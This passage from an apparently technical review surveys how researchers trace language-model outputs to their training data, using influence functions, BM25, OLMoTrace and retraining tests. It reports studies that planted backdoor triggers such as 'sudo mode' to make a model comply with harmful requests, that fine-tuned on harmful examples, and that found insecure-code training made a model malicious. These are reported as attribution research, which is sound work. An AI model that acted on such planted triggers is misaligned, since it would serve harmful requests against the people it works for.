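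Those percentages come from a version of tail-patching that takes one training step on the top $k$ sequences and measures the change, up or down, in the probability of the generated text. The next table compares methods on two small GPT-2-style models. Gecko is a model that matches texts by meaning.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Novels and other books, top 1 | Novels and other books, top 10 |
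|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 2% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| BM25 | 159% | 57% | 76% | 103% |
| TrackStar | 4% | 9% | 62% | 56% |
| Gecko | 44% | 30% | 128% | 216% |
| DABGO | 134% | 78% | 98% | 355% |

DABGO did best with ten sequences on both corpora, but the test favours it. Tail-patching takes a gradient step on the training text and measures the effect on the output. DABGO does the reverse, and to first order both depend on how similar the two gradients are. The test also uses absolute values, so a sequence that makes the output less likely counts as a success. TrackStar ran without the query-specific part of its Hessian, which may be one reason it did hardly better than chance.

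Retraining is a fairer test. For four generated texts, the researchers removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 sequences from the corpus of books and trained the model again. The loss on the generated text rose more after they removed DABGO's top sequences than after they removed those of the other methods. However, four texts is a small sample. The training blocks also overlapped by half, so most of a removed block's text may have remained in its neighbours.

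DABGO needs no stored gradients, but it has to run the model over the whole corpus twice for every query. This is feasible for the two million tokens of the books but impractical for a modern pretraining corpus.

### What someone needs in order to run these methods

The methods place different demands on whoever wants an explanation.

| Method | Needed besides the training text | Work for a new query |
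|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Final parameters | Gradients for all candidate sequences, shared between queries in a batch |
| TRAK, LoGra | Final parameters | Dot products with stored vectors |
| TrackStar | Final parameters and the optimiser's averages | Dot products with stored vectors |
| AdamW-influence | A record of every training step | Dot products with stored vectors |
| MAGIC | An exactly repeatable training run | A backward pass through the run |
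| DABGO | Final parameters | Short training, then two runs over the corpus |

Many of these methods now have software implementations. Kronfluence implements EK-FAC. LogIX and Bergson can compress training gradients and store them for later queries, and Bergson integrates with a widely used training program from Hugging Face. dattri-LLM, a library by Liu and colleagues, includes TracIn, EK-FAC and AdamW-influence, and can collect gradients from an existing training run without changes to the training code.

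Much of the efficiency comes from deciding when to build the full gradient. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, keeping $a$ and $s$ for each of 512 tokens takes 10.5 million numbers, compared with 67 million for the full gradient. Beyond about 3,277 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. Sequence length also affects how much computation it takes to compare two sequences using $a$ and $s$, because every token in one must be compared with every token in the other. For each layer, dattri-LLM estimates the resources both options need and chooses the one that needs less.

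Liu and colleagues report that, in their own tests, their library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor and handled models with 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors. Each speed test scored 512 training sequences, so the result shows that a very large model fits on the hardware, but scoring its entire pretraining corpus would be a far larger task.

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters secret. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether an outsider can compute influence scores on a proxy model instead. The outsider guesses details such as the number of layers and trains the proxy on the same data. If the outsider can query the company's model, they can also train the proxy to imitate its outputs.

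The proxy's scores approximated the target's well when both had the same type of architecture, even if their sizes differed. They did not when the architectures were of different types, and having the proxy imitate the target's outputs did not fix this. Scores from an untrained network were still informative, which is convenient for someone who wants to select data before an expensive run. It also means that part of what an influence score measures comes from the data and the architecture, and would be the same for any model of that type. Zhang and colleagues note that the linear datamodeling score, a common measure of accuracy, can't measure how well a method explains one particular trained model.

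In all five of their scenarios, they assume the outsider has the full training set, and they cite disclosure rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. But a summary is not enough for any method in the table, because each needs the text itself to compute a gradient or a loss.

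## Searching the training text for matching passages

Searching for training text that resembles the output takes far less computation than estimating influence, because it needs no gradients. It is the text version of matching a generated picture to its nearest training images. The search can look for the same words in the same order, rare words that both texts share, or similar meaning.

### Exact matches of long word sequences

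*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of a chatbot's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The Allen Institute for AI offers the tool for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

The search is fast because the software has sorted the text in advance. Its index, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For a corpus that consists only of "the cat sat on the mat", the order is:

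1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Suppose the model writes "the cat slept on the mat". The software looks up the whole sentence, which would belong between entries 5 and 6. One of these two neighbours must contain the longest match for the sentence's opening words, here "the cat". The software repeats this starting from each later word and discards matches that lie inside longer ones, leaving "the cat" and "on the mat". Each lookup takes about 40 steps, because every step halves the part of the list left to search.

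The full procedure has five steps:

1. Find the longest matches. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, and can't begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each match, and keep the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
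4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the answer as the search terms.

Step 2 favours matches that are long or contain rare words. A match of three tokens that each make up a millionth of the corpus counts as much as a match of nine tokens that each make up a hundredth, because multiplying the token frequencies gives $10^{-18}$ in both cases.

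In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine without a graphics processor. GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant. The percentage may be slightly too high, because the developers also used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the tool.

The matches may not cover the part of an answer that most needs explaining. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by an OLMo model, 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision. A small share is expected because a decision is probably only a few words long, but we still learn little from the matches about where the judgement came from.

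### What an exact search misses

Small changes break exact matches. In computer code, for example, renaming a variable interrupts the match wherever the name occurs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, but scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method on snippets of more than 15 tokens. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which average 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result.

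A model can reproduce a long passage that an exact search can't find in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted these 50-token sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. Across the model sizes they tested, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

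This happens because a text usually counts as being in the training data only if the two share a run of at least $n$ tokens. With $n = 50$, the filter removed only exact copies of these sequences. A copy that differs in its 25th token shares a run of only 25 tokens with the original, so it stays in the data, and the model can learn the passage from it. The researchers found near-copies of every surviving sequence they looked up.

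Stricter filters helped but did not solve the problem. With $n = 5$, the models still completed about 1% of the sequences, though these were more often predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers also showed that someone can deliberately fine-tune a model to complete a text using data that contains no long run of words from it. So a search that finds no copy of a long passage doesn't show that the model composed it independently.

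### Keywords and similar meaning

BM25 ignores word order. Write $c_w$ for the number of times the word $w$ occurs in document $D$, $|D|$ for the document's length and $\bar d$ for the average length. The score of $D$ for the search text $Q$ is

$$\sum_{w\in Q}\text{idf}(w)\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,c_w}{c_w+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|D|/\bar d\right)}.$$

The weight $\text{idf}(w)$ is roughly the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain $w$. In a corpus of one million documents, a name in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, while a word in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The fraction limits the effect of repetition, so with the common setting $k_1 = 1.2$, ten occurrences in a document of average length count about twice as much as one. The constant $b$, often 0.75, determines how much the formula penalises long documents.

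Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, then ranks documents by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the output's. This lets it match "doctor" with "physician", which BM25 can't do. The vectors can come from a separate network, such as Gecko, or from the activations of the model that produced the output. Like BM25, a search that uses a separate network returns the same passages for the same output, no matter which model wrote it.

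An early comparison suggested that similarity measures can do nearly as well as influence functions. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, removed the 500 training examples ranked highest for a text classifier's prediction, then retrained the classifier. For film reviews, the probability of the original label fell by 0.54 with the best similarity measure and by 0.53 with influence functions. Influence functions did better when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with a fall of 0.41 against 0.31 for similarity. Similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds per prediction, while influence functions for the top five layers took about five minutes.

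However, these similarities used the classifier's own features, which depend on its training. The removal test also restricted influence functions to the last layer.

### Finding the passages that state a fact

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the FTRACE-TREX dataset that Yu and colleagues later used for their removal test. They fine-tuned mT5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, on Wikipedia sentences with a name missing. They then selected facts the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and checked how highly each method ranked the sentences stating those facts.

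They also created a second dataset with invented facts about 5,000 invented entities. Each entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a question and the matching training text often used different words. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. For the real facts, it uses the better of the pretrained and fine-tuned models.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
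| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Embeddings from the model | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 0.68 | 1.00 |

BM25 did best on real facts, even though it had no access to the model and the test favoured the other methods. To limit computation, Akyürek and colleagues had the other methods rank only the correct sentences and up to 300 others. Searching the full dataset could only have lowered the other methods' scores and would not have changed BM25's. However, BM25 led only at the top of the ranking, and the share of correct sentences in the top ten was 61% for BM25 and 62% for the combined method.

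BM25 had two advantages over TracIn on real facts that it lacked on invented ones. The questions shared names with the sentences, and mT5 had already been pretrained on Wikipedia. If the model had partly learned a fact before fine-tuning, the gradients during fine-tuning would be small, leaving TracIn little to measure.

Later tests on GPT-style models mostly gave the same result for real facts. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model on a smaller version of FTRACE-TREX and measured a mean reciprocal rank of 0.68 for BM25, 0.35 for the best alternative and 0.20 for EK-FAC. When Chang and colleagues searched their model's entire pretraining corpus, BM25 reached 0.69 and TrackStar 0.34.

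TrackStar's passages still had more effect on the model. One further training step on them raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller collection, TrackStar's passages raised it by 0.90%, while sentences annotated as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

Gradient methods have since caught up with BM25 in at least one test of finding the right documents. When Yu and colleagues added distractors to their invented functions, the best of eleven standard gradient scores had an average recall of only 0.15, but their modified version of EK-FAC slightly outperformed BM25. BM25 could rely on distinctive function names in this test, so its high recall is weak evidence of how well it would handle a paraphrase.

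### A test with look-alike documents

*DataDignity*, by researchers at Microsoft, tries to make such shortcuts less useful. Its FakeWiki collection contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles that three language models wrote about invented people, places and things. The researchers also created several versions of each article. Some paraphrase it or put its facts in a different context. Others, called "anti-documents", keep the name, the topic and much of the wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer questions about it.

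The researchers continued training nine open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on this collection. They then asked questions about the articles, directly or in four disguised forms. A search succeeded if its top ten results included the original article or another version that preserved the facts.

They compared eleven existing search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the model's activations for a document and vectors for the words in the answer. ScoringModel is a small network that learns from known pairs of answers and articles, with anti-documents among the wrong choices. The table gives the percentage of successful searches, averaged over the nine models.

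| Form of the question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The baseline uses whichever existing method did best for each model and form of question, which is generous in one respect. But the comparison includes neither BM25 nor any gradient method. Its only word-overlap method, MinHash, almost always failed, probably because it measures shared words as a fraction of all the words in both texts. An answer with 20 different words can score at most 0.1 against an article with 200, even if the article contains all 20. BM25 doesn't have this problem, and it handles rare words such as invented names well.

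ScoringModel also needs training examples whose correct document is already known. The researchers could supply these because they had created the articles, but such examples would be much harder to obtain for an ordinary web corpus.

### Resemblance, support and cause

A passage can resemble an output, support its content or have caused it, and each of these can hold without the other two.

A model may write that a certain bridge "opened to traffic in 1932", and a search may find the same words on a page about a different bridge. The page resembles the answer but doesn't support it. If thousands of other pages contain the phrase, removing this one from the training text probably wouldn't change the model's answer.

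A Korean page about the right bridge may give the same date. Such a page would support the answer but share almost no words with it. It may also have had no noticeable effect on the model's English output, since Grosse and colleagues found almost no influence between English and Korean in their smallest model.

Training text can also cause an output that it neither resembles nor supports. Fine-tuning on insecure code, as in the experiments by Kowal and colleagues, can make a model malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. If the model then gives a violent answer about revenge, a search for similar text would not find the code that caused it.

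Less extreme cases are common. Chang and colleagues studied a model that correctly answered "Addis Ababa" when asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died. TrackStar's top passage was about an American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The passage does not state where Shumye died, but it may have taught the model to associate the name with Ethiopia.

The three relations also often coincide. In the test on Wikipedia abstracts in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, a training step on BM25's top result changed the probability of the output far more than a step on a random passage. But a search alone can't show when they do. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating OLMoTrace's matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for it, and *DataDignity* warns that a high rank is not proof of cause. Establishing cause requires a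 test such as retraining without the passage.

### Why someone may still prefer a match

Users often need evidence for a claim rather than the cause of the model's output. A person checking whether the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair needs a reliable page that confirms it, even if the model learned the fact elsewhere. A passage about a different tower would not help them, even if it influenced the output. OLMoTrace often provides the address of a matching page, so the reader can judge the source.

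An author who suspects copying also needs to see the shared words. Both sides can verify an exact match by reading the two texts, but they could dispute the query, counterfactual and approximate Hessian that an influence score depends on. If the corpus contains hundreds of copies of her text, each copy's influence may be close to zero, but the match is just as easy to see.

A search can also cover the whole corpus in seconds, while many influence estimates cover only a sample. If a relevant page is missing from the results, sampling is therefore less likely to be the reason, although the search method may still have missed it. Exact matching, BM25 and search with a separate embedding network do not require the model's parameters, but they do require the training text, which most companies that sell access to language models do not publish.

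## Checking whether an attribution is correct

An attribution method returns a ranking for any query, even if the calculation went wrong. Researchers check rankings with four kinds of test. From least to most demanding, they read the top results, look for sources they already know, remove the top-ranked data and retrain, or compare the scores with results from many models trained on random subsets of the data.

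### Reading the top results

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. The chatbot then gave instructions for insider trading, and they used four methods to look for the training example that most influenced this answer. DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence function, returned a request for ways to recycle paper. LiSSA and a plain product of gradients both returned an explanation of linear regression. The fourth method, which compares the model's activations for two texts, returned instructions for stealing someone's identity.

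The identity theft example is the most believable, and in this case independent evidence supports it. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on each kind of example separately. The model complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on only harmless examples, and with 90.95% after fine-tuning on only harmful ones.

Usually there is no evidence to check an attribution against, and a reader's judgement is a poor substitute. A passage on the same topic as the answer may have had no effect on it, and a seemingly unrelated passage may have shaped it. Reading the attributed passages can still expose obvious failures, such as the same example ranking first for every query. This check works better if someone mixes in random passages and BM25's results without telling the reader which is which.

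### Planted and known sources

Researchers can also arrange the training so that they know the right answer in advance. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. They fine-tuned each copy of the model on either one photograph of an object or a few pictures in one style. Each run took about six minutes, so they could make more than 18,000 models and use them to generate over four million pictures. They then tested whether attribution methods could find the fine-tuning images among a million others.

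Wang and colleagues tested only similarity measures. With ready-made measures, 19% to 55% of the right images ranked in the top ten for objects, and 17% to 23% for styles. The scoring is imperfect because pretraining images also influenced the pictures but counted as wrong answers. The task is also easier than tracing an image from pretraining, since the model saw the planted image by itself at the end of training. When the model was instead fine-tuned on up to 100 unrelated images at once, the measures that did well on the original test still tended to do well, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.89, but with 1,000 images the correlation fell to 0.10.

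Li and colleagues ran comparable tests on two seven-billion-parameter language models, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. They counted a top result as correct if it belonged to the same category as the query, such as harmful requests or a particular type of sentence transformation. The table gives the percentage of correct top results for Llama 2. The random-choice column assumes equally sized categories in the last three tasks.

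| Task | Random choice | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 50 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 harmful examples among 80 | 25 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, 5 categories | 20 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations, 10 categories | 10 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
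| Arithmetic, 10 categories | 10 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |

In another test, researchers planted phrases in the training data, such as "sudo mode", that made the model comply with harmful requests. With one such phrase, the three gradient methods identified the right examples 72% to 73% of the time. With five, their accuracy fell to between 26% and 43%, while activation similarity stayed at 100%.

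A method that picked examples at random would be right 8% of the time, so noise alone can't explain the scores of 0.1% and 0.3% in the third row. Something must have pushed harmless examples to the top for almost every query. One possible cause is a few examples with very large gradients, which is the problem that TrackStar's scaling addresses.

Activation similarity was also less reliable further down the list. In the same test, harmful examples made up only 51% of its top 20 results for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral, the other model.

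The answer key assumes that the most influential examples belong to the query's category, which favours a method that measures how alike two texts are. Li and colleagues therefore trained new models on only the examples that each method had selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, the examples selected by activation similarity produced better models. This shows that they were good training examples, but the original model may still have relied on others.

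### Why the influence functions failed in these tests

Li and colleagues suggest three causes, one of which is the damping constant $\lambda$. They argue that in a large model fine-tuned with LoRA, the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, so $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$. The influence function then ranks examples in the same order as the gradient product.

The argument also requires $\lambda$ to be large compared with the curvature, because only then does the Hessian drop out. In a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse is $1/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is 10 where there is no curvature, but about 0.099 where the curvature is 10. The Hessian therefore matters a great deal in the few curved directions, where the gradients tend to lie. LiSSA and the gradient product gave nearly identical results, which suggests that $\lambda$ was often large compared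 with the curvature here. That may be a fault of the settings more than of influence functions.

They also cite uncertain convergence. During fine-tuning, the gradient methods had low and unstable accuracy, while activation similarity stayed highly accurate.

Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and hardly changed its compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples moved them the same distance but raised compliance by 91 percentage points. However, an influence function multiplies the estimated shift by the gradient of the query, so it can distinguish two shifts of equal length in different directions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the definition.

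### Pretraining with and without the evidence

*Under the Influence* extends the test to pretraining and adds a check that the known sources really mattered. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and take every sentence that has it out of the training text.
2. Train one model on the full text and another on the filtered text.
3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
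4. Count how many of the top ten results for these questions come from the sentences that the filter removed.

The models had GPT-2's architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers tested the gradient product, TrackStar and K-FAC, all with gradients scaled to length 1. They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct answer minus their influence on a wrong one, much like Ladhak and colleagues did. The table shows the best result of the three methods for the models trained on the most text.

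| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
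| Facts, mixed public-domain text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while the gradient product was consistently the weakest. BM25 was perfect at finding the reflexive pronouns and matched the best method on questions, but did worse on the rest. Contrasting the right answer with the wrong one puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts, because the two differ only in a name and BM25 searches for that name alone. It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct answer only.

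Many of the other top results were partly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive pronoun but might still help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". Among K-FAC's top results for facts from Wikipedia, 19% mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and the researchers attribute their high ranking to the scaling of the gradients. If the model did learn from partly relevant sentences, ranking them highly was correct and the percentages understate the method's accuracy. However, sentences with a matching pronoun or city are common, so their share of the top results is informative only when compared with their share of randomly chosen sentences.

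The answer key is weaker for facts than for grammar. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the model trained on the filtered text lost 261 that the full model knew. Its accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 103 facts, so it must have gained about 158 others. The researchers explain such gains by competition between answers. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model can correctly answer "Prague" to the question about the Czech Republic. But each model was trained only once, with the text in a different order, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance rather than to the removed sentences.

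The project took 1,730 GPU-hours. A university can afford that, but repeating the design for a leading language model would require at least one more pretraining run.

### Removing the top-ranked data

Removal tests need no assumption about what the right sources look like. Removing the same amount of random data gives a baseline, and removing the same amount of data found by a search such as BM25 gives a harder one.

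A related measure, brittleness, is the smallest number of training instances whose removal changes the model's answer. Checking every possible set is impossible, so researchers use the attribution scores to choose which sets to test. As Deng and colleagues note, this usually assumes that the effect of removing a set is the sum of its members' scores. If removing the 50 highest-scoring instances changes the answer, the brittleness is at most 50. If removing the top 5,000 does not change it, either the answer is robust or the scores are poor.

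A removal test can also fail because the wrong unit was scored, for example whole documents instead of tokens. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, got worse by 21%. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated outlier tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then separated these and penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

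Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether weak removal effects mean that the method picked the wrong examples. They used four open models with one to seven billion parameters. The query was the average log-probability of replies that decline to answer 300 unanswerable questions, such as how long it will be until AI takes over the world. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and took 2.5% from each end. In one "helpful" example, the reply declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In a "harmful" one, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply is a confident answer.

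They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen examples. All runs for a model started from the same parameters and used the data in the same order.

Deleting or doubling the training examples had unstable effects on how often the models declined unanswerable questions, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Giving the examples other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers in the examples to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to answer made the models decline less often. These changes were generally larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

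They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on a seven-billion-parameter model. The next table shows average scores on five safety tests, where higher is better. With the data unchanged, the average was 0.81.

| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" end | "Harmful" end | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Double their weight | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
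| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the influence scores were correct, deleting "helpful" examples would lower the model's score and deleting "harmful" ones would raise it. Deleting either kind lowered it slightly, and deleting random examples lowered it more. Rewriting the examples' answers had much larger effects, but only partly because of which examples were selected. When the new answers discouraged refusal, rewriting random examples lowered the average score from 0.81 to 0.55. Rewriting "helpful" examples lowered it by 0.09 more than that, while rewriting "harmful" ones lowered it no more than rewriting random ones.

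Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can find examples worth changing even if changing their weight does little. The results support this, particularly for unanswerable questions. But rewriting tests how a new answer to a question could affect the model, while explaining the model's behaviour requires knowing how the original answer affected it. The deletion results give little sign that the selected answers were responsible for that behaviour.

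### The linear datamodeling score

Removal tests check only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, uses all the scores to predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets. Let $\tau_i$ be the score of instance $z_i$, with a positive score meaning that the instance raises the query $f$. For a subset $S_j$, the predicted value is the sum

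$$g(S_j) = \sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau_i.$$

The researcher then trains a model on each of $m$ subsets of equal size and records the actual values $f(\hat\theta_{S_j})$. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists. Without ties,

$$\text{LDS} = 1-\frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the predicted and the actual rank of subset $j$. The score is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

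An example is the model that fits the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, with its output, 3, as the query. The influence function estimates that each number $z$ raises the mean by $(z-3)/4$, so the scores are −0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.75. GMValuator's similarity credit, based on plain distance from 3, assigns shares of 9%, 24%, 64% and 3%. Retraining on four subsets of two numbers each gives the following results.

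| Subset | Actual output | Sum of influence scores | Sum of similarity shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 32% |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 88% |
| 1, 6 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 3, 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 68% |

The influence scores put the subsets in the right order, so their LDS is 1. From lowest to highest, the similarity shares rank the subsets 2, 4, 1 and 3 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squared rank differences add up to $1+4+4+1 = 10$, so the LDS is $1-60/60 = 0$.

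Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. In the example, the actual outputs differ from 3 by twice as much as the influence scores predict, but this doesn't change the correlation. Four subsets are also too few in practice, because a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. Deng and colleagues put the usual number at tens to hundreds of trained models.

Randomness in training also limits the score. If random variation between runs is as large as the variation between subsets, even perfect predictions reach a correlation of only about 0.7. Averaging several runs per subset raises this limit but multiplies the compute required.

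Some instances' scores can also be wrong even when the LDS is high. The subsets typically leave out a large share of the data at once, so errors in individual scores can cancel.

### What is feasible for a large language model

| Test | Training needed | What success shows | What remains open | Feasible for a large pretrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the top results | None | There is no obvious failure | Whether the texts had any effect | Yes |
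| Planted sources | One fine-tuning run per test | The method can find a strong, recent source | Whether it can find weak influences from pretraining | Yes, for fine-tuning data |
| Filtered pretraining | One run with the evidence and one without | The method finds data that the model needed | Which sentences within that data mattered | Only with small models |
| Removing top-ranked data | One run per set, plus controls | The set matters as a whole | Whether individual scores are right | For fine-tuning data |
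| Linear datamodeling score | Tens to hundreds of runs | The scores predict the order of results | The size of effects, and the explanation of one particular model | No |

Park and colleagues computed the LDS on only one text generator, which had about 300 million parameters. Tests that compared influence estimates for GANs with the results of retraining also used small models. Such tests can show that a method works in principle, but a particular attribution for a large model usually goes unchecked.

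### Replies to the poor results

The dispute goes back at least to 2021, when Basu, Pope and Feizi published *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. According to Deng and colleagues, the paper showed that influence functions are sensitive to model size and several training settings. Deng and colleagues also cite later evidence that the accuracy of influence functions depends on the damping constant and is much worse when the constant is too small.

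Defenders reply that if influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman objective, as Bae and colleagues found, then retraining from scratch, which many of the tests use, is the wrong comparison. The same objection applies to the deletions by Luo and colleagues, who retrained from the original parameters. But if the defenders are right, the scores explain less, because they describe only a small adjustment to the finished model.

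Mlodozeniec and colleagues develop another reply, which is that noise between training runs explains the poor results. This is convincing for single instances, because Deng and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained without one instance were indistinguishable from the original even after averaging over several runs. It is less convincing when researchers delete 2.5% of the data and random deletions have as much effect. Noise between runs also can't explain the low scores in the tests by Li and colleagues, which compared rankings with known categories and didn't depend on retraining.

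A method can be useful without being exact. Terashita and colleagues improved GANs with scores that ranked individual images only slightly better than chance, and Luo and colleagues found examples worth rewriting. Because these successes depend on averages over many instances, they would not justify paying one artist more than another or blaming a single web page.

### Judging attribution by the decisions it improves

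Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attribution by how useful it is for choosing pretraining data. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it was computed for, but if attribution reveals a general property that makes text useful, developers can look for that property in new data. Matlin and colleagues propose comparing such criteria on a new corpus with selection methods that need less compute, such as selecting text by its perplexity. Each approach would get the same total compute, including any spent on discovering the criteria. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if the criteria don't beat the other methods.

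A document's past contribution to a model can differ from its future value. If a page helped a model learn to add early in training, the model may learn nothing more from it once it can add. Developers should therefore not simply collect more of whatever had the most influence.

This standard guards against explanations that are merely plausible, because criteria have to work on data that wasn't used to find them. But it can favor a wrong explanation or give no credit to a correct one. A decision can succeed for reasons other than the supposed ones, and Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a successful change to the data doesn't confirm the explanation for it. A correct explanation can also be useless for the decision. Suppose an attribution correctly traces a false claim about vaccines to one website, but a simple filter would have removed that website anyway. The attribution would show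 no benefit in the proposed comparison, even though it was correct.

The standard is therefore more useful to developers choosing training data than to people who want to know where an output came from. Both groups can use another kind of evidence listed by Matlin and colleagues, predictions tested against results that were not used to make them. In the vaccine example, this would mean predicting how much less likely the model would be to produce the claim if the website were removed from the training data, then retraining a smaller model without it to check.

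### Signs that an attribution has failed

- The same few training instances rank at the top for unrelated queries.
- Removing the top-ranked data changes the output no more than removing the same amount of random data, in repeated runs.
- Removing the data and giving it more weight both move the output in the same direction.
- The method finds planted sources no more often than random choice would.
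- The ranking changes substantially with the random seed, the damping constant or a trivial rewording of the query.
- The top results look convincing only after someone has discarded the ones that don't.

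## When removing any single instance changes nothing

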